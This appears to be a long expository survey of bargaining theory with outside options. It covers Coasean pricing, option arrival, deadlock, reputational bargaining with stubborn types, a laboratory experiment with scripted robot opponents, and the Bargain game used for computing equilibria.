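The option arrives in this round with probability λ, and otherwise the buyer is in the same position a round later. With δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the value of waiting, W, is 1.05. A buyer whose option has not arrived refuses any price that leaves it with less than W.

If the buyer had the outside option from the start, the gains from a deal would be 8 with a high-value buyer and 4 with a low-value buyer, as in the one-offer example, and the low-value buyer would be the strong type. If fewer than half of buyers had the low value, the seller would ask 8, and low-value buyers would take their outside option of 2. If more than half had the low value, the seller would ask 4 and everyone would buy.

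### Arrival in public

Suppose first that the seller sees the option arrive. From then on the buyer can leave at any time, so the argument for permanent options applies. Both types of buyer leave at once, the low-value buyer because the seller will never ask less than 4, and the high-value buyer because the seller would ask 8 of anyone who stayed.

Until then, the seller can screen by lowering its price. Let 40 per cent of buyers have the low value, with δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1. The last price is 6 − 1.05 = 4.95, which both types accept. A high-value buyer who refuses to buy one round earlier gets 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise buys at 4.95 in the last round. Refusing is therefore worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 5.05 = 4.29, so the buyer will pay up to 5.71. The seller opens at 5.71, sells to all the high-value buyers, and then sells at 4.95 to the low-value buyers who have not left by the next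 round. It earns 5.03 on average, compared with 4.8 if every buyer had the option from the start.

As the time between offers shrinks to zero, the first price falls toward 6 minus the value of waiting. If the option arrives at a rate equal to the discount rate, waiting is worth half of 2, or 1, so the price tends to 5.

| When the option is available | First price if fewer than half of buyers have the low value | First price if more than half do |
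|---|---|---|
| From the start | 8 | 4 |
| Arrives at the discount rate, very frequent offers | 5 | 5 |
| Arrives at nine times the discount rate, very frequent offers | 4.2 | 4.2 |

In the first column, the price falls towards 4 as options arrive faster, but jumps to 8 if the option is already available. Hwang and Li explain that even a very fast arrival is unlikely to happen between two offers a moment apart, so in that moment the buyer and the seller bargain almost as if there were no option. If the time between offers stays fixed and λ approaches 1, the jump disappears and the first price tends to 8.

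This weakens Board and Pycia's explanation of why shops post prices instead of haggling, which relies on the theorem for permanent options. Hwang and Li argue that if shoppers come across other sellers at random, explaining posted prices requires assuming that the shop can commit to its price.

The order of moves within a round also matters when arrivals are public. If the option may arrive just before the seller names a price, a patient seller may prefer to make no serious offer until it sees the option arrive. It can then charge 8 or 4 without being tempted to cut the price later, a commitment it could not make without the buyer's option.

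### Arrival in private

When the seller cannot see whether the buyer's outside option has arrived, it gets conflicting evidence from a buyer who refuses a price but keeps bargaining. The refusal suggests a low value. Staying suggests either that the option has not arrived or that the buyer has a high value and hopes for a better price.

The second inference holds because the two types treat an option differently. A low-value buyer never expects a gain of more than 2 from the seller, so it leaves as soon as it can. A high-value buyer who expects a price near 5 soon would gain 5 by staying, so it ignores an option worth 2. (If the seller's prices are still far above that, both types leave, and staying says nothing about the value.)

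Let q be the seller's probability that the buyer has the low value, and β (beta) the probability that a high-value buyer accepts the current price. After a refusal, if only low-value buyers take the option, the new probability q′ satisfies

q′/(1 − q′) = q/(1 − q) × (1 − λ)/(1 − β).

Suppose the seller initially puts probability q = 0.4 on the buyer having a low value. Half of the high-value buyers accept the offer, and low-value buyers leave if the outside option arrives. If the buyer neither accepts nor leaves, q rises to 0.55 when the arrival probability is 0.1, stays at 0.4 when it is 0.5, and falls to 0.21 when it is 0.8. The seller becomes more pessimistic only if high-value buyers accept at a higher rate than low-value buyers leave.

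Falling prices depend on that pessimism, and Hwang and Li show that it can fail near the end of the sequence. Take the last three prices when the parties are very patient, and let ε be the small fraction of value that one round of delay costs. The last price is close to 4, because waiting for the option is worth almost 2. A high-value buyer gains 6 at that price, so it will pay about 6ε more to buy one round earlier and 12ε more to buy two rounds earlier. The seller moves from the highest of the three prices to the middle one at a belief that makes it indifferent between them. Low-value buyers refuse both, so only the high-value buyers affect the comparison:

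- The middle price earns 4 + 6ε from each of them.
- The highest price earns 4 + 12ε from the fraction β who accept it. The others are worth 4 to the seller a round later, or 4 − 4ε now.

The two are equal when 12β − 4(1 − β) = 6, which gives β = 10/16 = 0.625. If λ is above 0.625, low-value buyers leave faster than high-value ones accept. A refusal then makes the seller more optimistic, so the seller has no reason to move to the next lower price, and the falling-price equilibrium breaks down.

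The problem arises only if the seller would want to try several prices. When options arrive this often, a high price is risky, because a low-value buyer who refuses it will probably be gone by the next round. With λ = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, a seller in this kind of equilibrium would immediately ask for about 4 unless it thought that fewer than 2 per cent of buyers had the low value. When offers are very frequent, an option is very unlikely to arrive between two of them, so a falling-price equilibrium exists again, with a first price that tends to 5 as in the public case.

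This is not the only equilibrium, however. Hwang and Li (2017), in *Transparency of outside options in bargaining*, the published version of this work, find an essentially unique equilibrium when arrivals are public, but private arrivals may bring extra delay and several equilibria, some without the fall to a low price. The seller benefits from not seeing the option. The buyer would like to commit in advance to making arrivals public, but does not want to disclose an option once it has arrived. The example suggests why. A buyer who shows an option and stays is evidently not the low-value kind, who would have left, so the seller asks 8. A buyer who keeps quiet can still hope for a price near 5. Disclosure would therefore cost the buyer about 3, whereas in the one-offer game proof of an outside option was at worst useless.

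### Deadlock

The two inferences can also cancel exactly, so that the uninformed party learns nothing however long the talks last. Hwang (2018), in *A theory of bargaining deadlock*, built an equilibrium on this possibility. In the model, a buyer makes offers to a seller who alone knows the product's quality, and the outside option is worth more to a seller with a better product. For example, an entrepreneur selling a company to an equity fund may receive a bid from a competitor who understands the business, and that bid will be high if the company is good.

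The running example fits this model with the same amounts. The uninformed party offers the other a share of 10, and the informed party's option is worth 6 to the strong type and 2 to the weak type. Now the option arrives unseen, after a year on average, both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and offers are very frequent. Waiting for the option is worth 6/1.05 = 5.71 to the strong type and 2/1.05 = 1.90 to the weak type.

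An offer of 5.71 ends the talks, because both types accept it, and leaves the uninformed party with 4.29. The alternative is to keep offering 2, which only weak types ever accept. In the deadlock, three things happen at once:

- Strong types refuse 2 and leave as soon as their option arrives.
- Weak types accept 2 at the same rate as strong types leave, and ignore their own option.
- The uninformed party offers 2 almost all the time but occasionally, at random, offers 5.71.

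Both types leave the talks at the same rate, so the probability that a remaining party is strong never changes. Each side's behaviour keeps the other indifferent. A weak type that holds out for a year loses about 5 per cent of 2, or 0.1, while an offer of 5.71 would bring it 3.71 more than accepting 2. It is indifferent between accepting 2 and holding out if the high offer comes at a rate of about 0.1/3.71, or 2.7 per cent a year. The uninformed party is indifferent between the two offers when the probability of a strong type is 43.75 per cent. Offering 2 for ever would earn it 8/1.05 = 7.62 on average from a weak type and nothing from a strong one, which at that probability gives an expected 4.29, the amount it would keep by offering 5.71.

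A slightly better offer, such as 3, would not bring faster agreement. If weak types accepted it faster than strong types left, anyone who refused would look more likely to be strong. The uninformed party would then offer 5.71 in the next round, so a weak type would do better to refuse and wait.

With q = 0.4, one weak type in seven accepts 2 almost immediately, which raises the probability of a strong type among the rest to 43.75 per cent. A deadlock follows, with an expected length of 0.97 years according to the formulas in the working paper, *A Theory of Bargaining Deadlock* (Hwang, 2013). About 55 per cent of deadlocks end when a weak type gives in, about 43 per cent when a strong type leaves with its option, and the remaining few when the uninformed party concedes. The expected loss of surplus is 1.91, compared with 1.6 when the options are available from the start. If q were above 43.75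 per cent, the uninformed party would offer 5.71 immediately and no surplus would be lost.

To an observer, this looks like two stubborn parties repeating themselves until one suddenly gives way. Economists often model such standoffs by assuming that some people always insist on a fixed share, but this equilibrium has no such people. During the deadlock, the uninformed party would do just as well by offering 5.71, and a weak type would do just as well by accepting 2. A strong type refuses 2 only because waiting for its option is worth more.

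The deadlock can occur only if options arrive fairly often, here at a rate of at least about 3.7 times the discount rate. Even then, the running example has another equilibrium in which the uninformed party raises its offer to 5.71 almost at once and everybody agrees. There is more reason to expect the deadlock when the hidden fact also determines what the uninformed party gains, as in the sale of a company. If a weak company is worth less to the fund than the price a strong one requires, the fund can lose money by paying that price to everyone. Under a somewhat stricter version of this condition, the deadlock is the only equilibrium in which the fund never offers less when it is more confident of quality. In every other equilibrium, talks can also outlast any given date, provided that the fund starts out pessimistic enough.

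The delay shrinks as options arrive faster. If they came once a week on average, the delay would be about a week, and the cut-off belief would be close to one half, as in the one-offer game. As the arrival rate grows without bound, the parties' behaviour approaches what it would be if the option had been there from the start.

### Delay that survives fast arrivals

Delay need not vanish if the buyer's value and the value of its outside option are both hidden and tend to rise together. In *Delay in Bargaining with Outside Options*, Dongkyu Chang (2016) first considers a seller that can commit to a plan, and shows that the most profitable plan can include a deliberate wait even when the option is available throughout.

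Suppose that 80 per cent of buyers value the good at 10 and have an option worth 3, while the others value it at 6 and have an option worth 1. If the seller could name only one price, it would choose 7, which only the first group would pay, and earn 5.6. A price of 5, which everyone would pay, earns 5. The seller can do better by asking 7 now and promising a price of 4 after a wait that destroys half the value of any deal:

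| Buyer | Buys now at 7 | Waits and buys at 4 | Leaves for the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the good at 10, option worth 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Values the good at 6, option worth 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

High-value buyers are willing to pay 7 at once and low-value buyers are willing to wait, assuming that an indifferent party does what the plan requires. The seller earns 5.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 6. Waiting separates the two types because a buyer must leave its option unused in the meantime, and it loses more by doing so when the option is better. If the option were worth 2 to everyone, a late price low enough to keep low-value buyers waiting would be worth more than 2 to high-value buyers, who would no longer pay the full price now. The extra sales would make up for this only if selling to everyone immediately would too.

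A lottery does not work as well as a delay. If the seller gave low-value buyers an even chance of buying at 4 today, a high-value buyer who pretended to be one of them would gain 6 half the time and could take its outside option of 3 the other half. This averages 4.5, more than the 3 it gets by paying 7. Lotteries and delays are interchangeable in ordinary selling problems, but not here, because the buyer can still take its outside option after losing.

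In a later paper, *Optimal sales mechanism with outside options*, Chang (2021) finds that the seller's best plan makes some buyers wait if option values differ widely enough between buyers. The plan also includes an advance payment, which the seller later returns as a discount. Buyers who have paid have more reason to stay, because they would lose the discount by leaving.

Such a plan fails if the seller cannot commit to it. Once the high-value buyers have paid 7, the seller knows that the remaining buyer would pay 5 today, so it wants to sell immediately. High-value buyers foresee this and refuse to pay 7. If the options are available from the start, the theorem for permanent options applies, so the seller asks 7 in every round and earns 5.6, and nobody waits.

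The waiting plan becomes possible again if the options arrive at random and unseen. Chang proves this for three types, one of which gains nothing from buying once its option has arrived. When options arrive fast, that type buys only at a very low price. If the seller offers an early discount, everyone switches to the falling-price equilibrium, where the price drops almost immediately to that level, so the seller holds its first price for the full wait. This punishment is impossible when options are permanent, because no falling-price equilibrium exists then.

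As arrivals become faster, the seller's profit in this equilibrium approaches what it would earn with commitment, and the first wait does not shrink. Chang concludes that sellers benefit from reaching customers before competitors do, which could explain races to launch a product first. But that benefit depends on which equilibrium the parties play. The same argument gives equilibria with every profit from almost nothing up to the commitment level, so a seller who arrives first could also do much worse than one whose customers already have an alternative.

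The models differ in what the uninformed party cannot see, and their predictions diverge even when options arrive almost instantly:

| Model | Hidden from the uninformed party | Availability of the option | Result when arrivals are very fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and Pycia | The gain from a deal | From the start | Same price in every round, no delay |
| Hwang and Li, public arrival | The buyer's value | Arrives, and both see it | Price near the lowest acceptable level, no delay |
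| Hwang, deadlock equilibrium | The type, and whether the option has arrived | Arrives unseen | Standoff shrinks to nothing |
| Chang, seller's best equilibrium | The buyer's value, the option's value, and whether it has arrived | Arrives unseen | Delay remains |

In the last three rows, the parties can make offers much faster than options arrive, no matter how fast options arrive. Chang and Lee (2022), in *Price skimming*, obtain a similar result in a different way. They assume that both the buyer's value and the value of its option are hidden, and show that a seller without any power to commit can earn the full commitment profit in some equilibrium if, and only if, there is a positive probability that the buyer's option is worth zero. A buyer whose option is worth zero loses nothing by staying after refusing an offer, so the seller can expect some buyers to remain who would buy at a lower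 price. This makes the threat of a price collapse credible, and that threat can hold the seller to its plan even though every buyer can leave from the first round.

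## Bluffing, off-path beliefs and the multiplicity of equilibria

In Board and Pycia's theorem and in the models of arriving options, the uninformed party makes every offer. In practice, most people who know their own outside options also make offers, and an offer can reveal the option behind it. The outcome then depends on how the uninformed party interprets a demand it did not expect.

### One game, several outcomes

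Suppose that in the running example the informed party speaks first and demands a share of the 10. If the uninformed party refuses, the game moves to a second round, with a discount factor of 0.9, and a coin toss decides who makes the final offer. If the informed party wins the toss, it demands the whole 10. If the uninformed party wins, it offers 2 or 6, whichever is better given its belief, and a strong type that is offered 2 leaves with 6. Strong types again make up 40 per cent of informed parties.

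The uninformed party's reply to the first demand depends on whom it thinks it is facing:

| Believed probability that the demand comes from a strong type | Value of refusing | Highest demand it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 × ½ × 8 = 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 × ½ × 4.8 = 2.16 | 7.84 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.9 × ½ × 4 = 1.8 | 8.2 |

If a strong type is refused, it gets 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 6) = 7.2 on average, whatever the other side believes, so it won't settle for less.

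Now suppose that both types demand 7.2 and that the uninformed party treats any other demand as proof of weakness. It accepts 7.2, because the 2.8 it keeps is more than the 2.16 it expects from refusing. A weak type that asked for 7.5 would be refused and get 5.4 on average, and no other unexpected demand would get it more than 6.4. A strong type could get at most 7.2 by deviating. Neither type gains by deviating, so this is an equilibrium. The same reasoning holds for any shared demand from 7.2 to 7.84.

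The same suspicion also supports a wasteful equilibrium. All strong types and two thirds of weak types demand 9, while the remaining weak types demand 6.4. The uninformed party accepts 6.4 and refuses 9. After a demand of 9, the two types are equally likely, so the uninformed party is indifferent between its two final offers, and it offers 6 with probability 5/9. Weak types are then indifferent between the two demands, since each gives them an expected payoff of 6.4. Four fifths of the talks go to a second round, and some strong types leave.

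| Equilibrium | Uninformed party | Weak type | Strong type | Expected surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody demands 7.2 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Everybody demands 7.84 | 2.16 | 7.84 | 7.84 | 0 |
| Demands of 9 and 6.4 | 2.16 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 1.12 |

All three equilibria are possible because the modeller is free to choose the belief that follows a move "off the path", one that nobody makes in equilibrium. If an unexpected demand left the belief at 40 per cent, anybody could ask for 7.84 and get it, and the first and third would no longer be equilibria.

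Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, describe a player who deviates from equilibrium as "punished with beliefs", meaning that the other side takes the player for the weakest possible type and responds accordingly. When a buyer and a seller each hide their valuation, this threat can support anything from no trade to the most efficient trade that any procedure could achieve. Theorists have tried to allow only reasonable beliefs, and anyone who computes equilibria by algorithm faces the same problem. But theorists often disagree about which beliefs are reasonable, and some natural restrictions lead to the odd prediction that nobody trades.

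### A small chance of stubbornness

The main remedy for the multiplicity of equilibria is to add one more piece of hidden information. With a small probability, a party is a committed (or stubborn) type, which always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Otherwise the party is flexible and cares only about its payoff. Roger Myerson introduced a stubborn type on one side of the bargain in 1991, and Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul put stubborn types on both sides in 2000.

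A stubborn party makes its demand regardless of what others would infer from it, so the demand has positive probability in every equilibrium and Bayes' rule determines the belief that follows. The modeller therefore can't simply assume that a flexible party that copies the demand will be taken for the weakest type.

Suppose a union on strike and a firm are dividing 10. Neither has an outside option, and each week of delay reduces what both eventually get by 5 per cent. The union insists on 6 and the firm on 7. Each is stubborn with a probability of 1 per cent. A flexible party can give in at any moment and take what the other side's demand leaves it, which is 3 for the union and 4 for the firm.

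After the start, each side has to give in at exactly the rate that keeps the other willing to wait:

- Waiting a week costs the union 5 per cent of 3, or 0.15. If the firm gives in, the union gets 6 instead of 3. The firm must therefore give in at a rate of 0.15/3, or 5 per cent a week.
- Waiting a week costs the firm 5 per cent of 4, or 0.2. If the union gives in, the firm gets 7 instead of 4. The union must therefore give in at a rate of 0.2/3, or 6.7 per cent a week.

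A party that could have conceded but hasn't looks more likely to be stubborn. Its reputation is the probability that it is stubborn, which grows at the rate at which the party was expected to concede. Starting from 1 per cent, the union's reputation would reach 100 per cent after 69 weeks and the firm's after 92.

These dates can't differ in equilibrium. If the union's reputation reached certainty in week 69, a flexible firm would give in at once, since it would have nothing left to wait for. Foreseeing this, a flexible union would not give in shortly before week 69, so its reputation would stop growing before reaching certainty. Both reputations must therefore reach certainty together, which is possible only if one side may concede at the start. The firm, whose reputation would otherwise reach certainty later, gives in immediately with a probability of 68 per cent. If it does not, its reputation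 jumps from 1 to 3.2 per cent and then also takes 69 weeks to reach certainty. The union gets 5.05 on average and the firm gets 4.

The union wins because its demand is more generous. It leaves the firm more, so delay costs the firm more, and the union has to concede faster to keep the firm waiting. The advantage grows as stubborn types become rarer, because the race gets longer and the faster rate has more time to tell:

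| Initial probability that each side is stubborn | Probability that the firm gives in at once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

If the two sides are equally patient, nobody can beat a demand of 5, because any demand incompatible with it leaves the other side less than 5. Each side therefore gets about 5, as in Rubinstein's game without hidden information, when stubborn parties can make many different demands and the chance of meeting a stubborn party is tiny. Fanning and Wolitzky stress that this result does not depend on who makes offers when, provided that both sides can make them often. A party that changes its demand shows that it is flexible. Myerson's argument implies that it will then give in almost immediately to an opponent who may still be stubborn, so changing a demand is nearly the same as conceding, whatever the procedure.

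Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, ran a laboratory version of this model in which subjects did copy the stubborn types that the experimenters had planted. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) reports that the subjects also made more aggressive demands and fought for longer than the theory predicts. In that paper's own model, a reputation can hurt its holder. A government that negotiates with two creditors at once cannot give in to one without showing the other that it is flexible. It never does better than it would in two separate negotiations, and it does worse if its initial reputation lies between those of the two creditors.

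The remedy also relies on stubborn parties having no choice of demand. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) lets them choose the demand from which they will be unable to retreat, with Theresa May's "red lines" in the Brexit talks as an example. Stubborn parties then avoid demands that would lead the other side to form unfavourable beliefs about them, so beliefs can again deter deviations. In one example, a tenth of players are stubborn, and in equilibrium everyone, stubborn or not, demands either a third or four fifths of the surplus. If a player makes any other demand that is incompatible with the opponent's, the opponent does not concede. If stubborn players are rare, any feasible payoff is possible in some equilibrium, for either type. The unique prediction survives in an older model by Shinsuke Kambe, where parties learn whether they are bound by a demand only after making it.

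### When leaving beats giving in

The union and the firm had no outside options. In Compte and Jehiel (2002), *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, both parties have one, and imitating an obstinate party may then gain them nothing.

Suppose that both sides have an outside option worth 3.5 and that stubborn parties always demand 7, which leaves 3 for the other side. A flexible party that was sure it faced a stubborn one would leave. If a flexible party copies the demand of 7 and its flexible opponent believes that the demand comes from a stubborn party, the opponent leaves and the imitator gets 3.5. The imitator could have had about 5 by making a moderate demand. No flexible party gains from demanding 7, so the opponent is right to conclude that anyone who does so is stubborn. Compte and Jehiel prove that there is then a unique perfect Bayesian equilibrium,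 in which each party reveals its flexibility as soon as possible. They reach a similar conclusion when the options may arrive only later, or when only one side has an option.

An outside option of 3.5 would have no effect in Rubinstein's game, because its holder gets about 5 anyway. Here the holder doesn't use it against a flexible opponent either, but its existence removes the reason to bluff.

The argument works only if stubborn types offer the opponent less than its outside option. If they demanded 6, the opponent would get 4 by giving in and 3.5 by leaving, so it would eventually give in and bluffing would be profitable again. If some stubborn types demand 7 and others demand 6, the outside option removes the incentive to demand 7 but not the incentive to demand 6.

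### Stubborn robots in the laboratory

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested this prediction with 392 students in Norway and Denmark, of whom 272 took part in the four main treatments. Pairs bargained by alternating offers over a sum that shrank by 10 per cent after each round. In two treatments, a quarter of each subject's opponents were robots that always demanded 70 per cent, and all subjects knew this. In two treatments, either side could end the talks, and each then received a third of the current sum. The robots' demand left an opponent 30 per cent, slightly less than this outside option, as the theory requires. Without stubborn opponents, the theory predicts that the first proposer asks for 53 per cent and gets it.

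Subjects played up to ten games, and the analysis leaves out the first three. Every screen had a button for demanding 70 per cent, so the button itself can't explain the differences between treatments.

| | Robots, no option | Robots, option | No robots, no option | No robots, option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 96 | 96 | 40 | 40 |
| First demands above two thirds | about 45% | 13% | 11% | 10% |

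With robots present, the option cut the share of people who demanded exactly 70 per cent from 45 to 13 per cent. It cut the average delay between human partners from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. Both effects are large, statistically strong and in the predicted direction.

Without robots, the option made no difference to demands. About 10 to 13 per cent of subjects asked for more than two thirds even when that was a mistake, and kept doing so in later games although their partners routinely refused. These people resemble real stubborn types, yet in the treatment without robots or options hardly anybody seems to have copied them. Heggedal and colleagues think that imitation requires a shared idea of what a stubborn opponent would demand, which the robots supplied. They tested another explanation, that people hide behind the robots to avoid looking greedy, by revealing after each game whether the opponent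 had been human. This changed the share of 70 per cent demands by less than one percentage point.

The option to leave saved no surplus overall, because people left too often. When robots were present, losses with and without the option differed by only 2 percentage points, well within the range of chance. The second player ended the talks immediately in 18 per cent of the matches between humans, and a substantial number did so after an offer worth more than a third. First demands that led to an immediate departure averaged 65 per cent, against 53 per cent for those accepted at once. Leaving gives both players the same amount, and Heggedal and colleagues attribute the excess departures to a dislike of unequal shares. Where the option was available with robots, human pairs lost 11 per cent of the surplus on average, but only 2 per cent in games that ended in agreement.

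The experiment supports Compte and Jehiel's account of bluffing under favourable conditions. There was only one greedy demand, which subjects knew in advance, and both sides could see the value of the outside option. Subjects were uncertain only about whether their opponent was stubborn.

### When stubborn parties make every kind of demand

Fanning, whose paper on the Coase conjecture appeared in *Econometrica* in May 2026, restores the hidden outside option and drops the assumption that stubborn parties are all greedy. A buyer knows its own value for a good and its own option, and the seller knows neither. The game has this order:

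1. The seller names a price.
2. The buyer accepts it, leaves for its option, or names a lower price.
3. If the buyer has named a lower price, both wait. At any moment the seller may accept the buyer's price, and the buyer may accept the seller's price or leave.

Each side is stubborn with a small probability, in which case it insists on one price. The prices that stubborn types insist on cover the whole relevant range, with small gaps between them. Unlike in Compte and Jehiel's model, flexible parties always copy some stubborn type, because a moderate one is always available.

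When stubborn types become very rare, the seller does about as well as if it could make one final offer at any price up to a cap. The cap is the larger of the lowest outside option any buyer might have and half the lowest value any buyer might place on the good. The buyer almost immediately accepts the price or leaves.

The cap follows from the race between reputations. As in the strike, the more generous side concedes faster, so it builds its reputation faster and wins. The seller's price leaves the buyer its value minus the price, and the buyer's counteroffer leaves the seller the amount offered. High-value buyers lose most by waiting, so they give in first, and after a limited time only the lowest-value buyers among those who would ever pay the seller's price remain. When stubborn types are very rare, the race lasts far longer than that, so Fanning finds that nearly all of it is between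 the seller and these last buyers. If they can offer the seller more than the seller's price leaves them, the seller expects to lose and gives in at once.

Suppose that buyers' values are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 and everybody's option is worth 0.05. A seller who makes all the offers, as in Board and Pycia's theorem, sells to buyers whose value exceeds the price p by at least 0.05. It maximises p(0.95 − p), which gives a price of 0.475 and an average profit of 0.28. About 41 per cent of buyers leave. In Fanning's game this price fails:

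| Seller's price | Lowest value that would accept | What the price leaves that buyer | Counteroffer that beats the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.05 | Just above 0.05 |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Just above 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | None |

At a price of 0.1, half the lowest value, the lowest-value buyer gains as much as the seller, and every counteroffer has to be lower than 0.1. The cap is therefore 0.1. Everybody buys, so the seller earns 0.1, a little over a third of its profit with commitment.

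The outside option sets the cap when it is worth more than half the lowest value. A buyer who accepts a price must keep at least the value of their option, so if the price is no higher than the lowest option, they keep at least as much as the seller receives. A counteroffer below the price is again less generous to the seller.

### Why some buyers still leave

Nobody leaves in the example just given, because even a buyer with the lowest value gets 0.1 from the deal and only 0.05 from its option. Some buyers may leave when the cap exceeds their gain from a deal. The running example is such a case if the uninformed party sells a good worth 10 to the buyer. The lowest option is 2 and half the value is 5, so the seller may keep up to 5. A price of 4 sells to both types, while a price of 5 sells only to the weak type and earns more when 5(1 − q) > 4, that is, when strong types make up less than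 a fifth of buyers.

| Probability of a strong type (q) | One-offer game: informed party's share | Surplus lost | Fanning's game: informed party's share | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

With q = 0.1, the weak type gets 5, as it would in Rubinstein's game if the other side could see its outside option, but the strong type opts out even though agreement would create a surplus of 4.

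A strong type facing a price of 5 could counter with a lower price and hold out. But Fanning shows that buyers who would rather leave than pay the seller's price always counter with the lowest price that any stubborn buyer demands, which is close to zero. A very low counteroffer gets a buyer a better deal if the seller gives in, but makes the seller slower to do so. The delay hurts these buyers less than others because they can take their outside option instead. The seller gains almost nothing by accepting a price near zero before they leave, so it holds firm and they leave at once.

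This also distinguishes two buyers whom Board and Pycia's seller would charge the same 0.5. The first values the good at 1 and hides its outside option, while the second hides its value and has an outside option worth almost nothing. In Fanning's game the first buyer still faces a price of about 0.5, because anyone who pays it keeps 0.5 and can't make a more generous counteroffer. Half of such buyers leave, although all of them would gain from some deal. The second buyer gets the good for almost nothing, because a buyer who values it at barely more than 0.5 would keep almost nothing at a price of 0.5 and can easily offer the seller more than it would keep.

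A better outside option for buyers can raise the seller's profit. If buyers' values are uniformly distributed from 1 to 5 and all buyers have the same outside option, raising the option's value from 0.5 to 1 raises the seller's price from 0.5 to 1 and the seller's profit from 0.5 to 0.75. In Board and Pycia's model, the same change would lower the seller's profit.

### What the cap depends on

The price cap requires many possible buyer values without large gaps between them. Suppose buyers value the good at either 0.2 or 1 and their option is worth 0.15. The formula gives a cap of 0.15, but the seller can charge 0.5. The low-value buyers would never pay that, and they won't stay and bluff because they lose too much by waiting. Only the high-value buyers would ever pay it, and they keep 0.5, so none of them can be more generous than the seller. If there were also buyers with values just above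 0.65, they would keep barely more than 0.15 at this price and could beat the seller with a counteroffer of 0.16.

Stubborn buyers' demands must also be varied. If no stubborn buyer asked for a very low price, buyers who meant to leave would have to make a more generous counteroffer. The seller would then lose more when they left, and the other buyers would have to concede more often to keep the seller waiting. The other buyers' reputations would grow faster, and all flexible buyers could benefit.

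Fanning also deals with his objection to Board and Pycia's model, that a buyer who could take its option beforehand would never start to bargain. If the wait before the talks is negligible, every buyer with something to gain comes to bargain, because a stubborn seller might ask for very little. A wait or a fee that is more than negligible outweighs this small chance of a low price, and buyers with low values stay away. The seller then charges half the lowest value among those who come, and all of them buy at once. An observer would see quick agreement and options that seem to play no part, and would miss the buyers who stayed away.

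These results apply to the limit in which stubborn types almost vanish. Away from that limit, Fanning's model can have several equilibria. Stubbornness may not be rare, since Heggedal and colleagues found that at least a tenth of their subjects were stubborn. Sanktjohanser cites a study of eBay's Best Offer system, in which many negotiations end in disagreement after a delay, and argues that models with few stubborn bargainers cannot easily explain this.

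## When a game tree stops hiding anything: the Bargain game

Off-path beliefs cause trouble only where a player cannot tell positions apart. If every information set held a single position, the modeller would have no beliefs to choose. In Bargain, a negotiation game for computer players, the two sides can bring this about by showing each other true but rough signals of their outside options. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) used Bargain to test methods for finding equilibria in large games. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026), they wrote that hidden information in their models of Bargain appears at the start and lasts only while somebody conceals a signal. That is true of the simplified models, with one qualification, but not of the game itself.

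### The rules

Bargain extends Deal or No Deal, a game that AI researchers have used for years. Li, Lanctot, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version of Deal or No Deal in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and basketballs in at most ten turns. Each knows only its own values for the items, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. Private values alone make this game very large, with about 13 trillion possible information states for the first player and 570 billion for the second. But hardly anybody wants to leave with nothing, and 482 of 483 games between human players ended in a deal.

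Bargain drops the conversation from the original game and gives each player something to leave for. With the settings that Konicki and colleagues used, it runs as follows:

1. Both players see a pool of items of up to three types.
2. Chance draws each player's private valuation, meaning what one item of each type is worth to that player. The whole pool is worth 10 to each. Every type is worth something to at least one player, and at least one type is worth something to both.
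3. Chance draws a signal for each player, high or low, with probabilities that both know.
4. Chance draws each player's outside option, a private bundle of items of the same types, from the bundles that fit the signal. A low signal means that the bundle is worth 1 to 5 to its owner, and a high signal means 6 to 10.
5. The players take turns for up to five rounds, with player 1 moving first in each. On its turn, a player accepts the other's latest offer, walks away, or proposes a division of the pool. With each proposal, it also chooses whether to reveal its signal.

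Konicki and colleagues call the bundle an "outside offer", but it is an outside option in the sense used here because its owner gets it only if the talks end without a deal. A player can withhold its signal but cannot falsify it. The signal is coarse evidence, like the letter that proved only that an option was worth more than 5.

If the players agree in round r, a share worth s gives a payoff of s × 0.99^(r − 1). If a player walks away in round r, or if the last round ends without a deal, each receives its outside option multiplied by 0.99^r. Leaving is therefore discounted one step more than agreeing in the same round, so a player with an outside option of 6 slightly prefers a deal worth 6 to leaving.

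Suppose that the pool holds one book, two hats and two balls:

| | Book | Hat | Ball | Outside option | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Two hats, worth 6 | High |
| Player 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | One ball, worth 2 | Low |

The talks might go like this:

| Turn | Move | Player 1's share | Player 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, player 1 | Asks for the book and both hats, reveals "high" | 8 | 4 |
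| Round 1, player 2 | Offers both hats, conceals its signal | 6 | 8 |
| Round 2, player 1 | Asks for both hats and one ball | 7 | 6 |
| Round 2, player 2 | Accepts | 7 | 6 |

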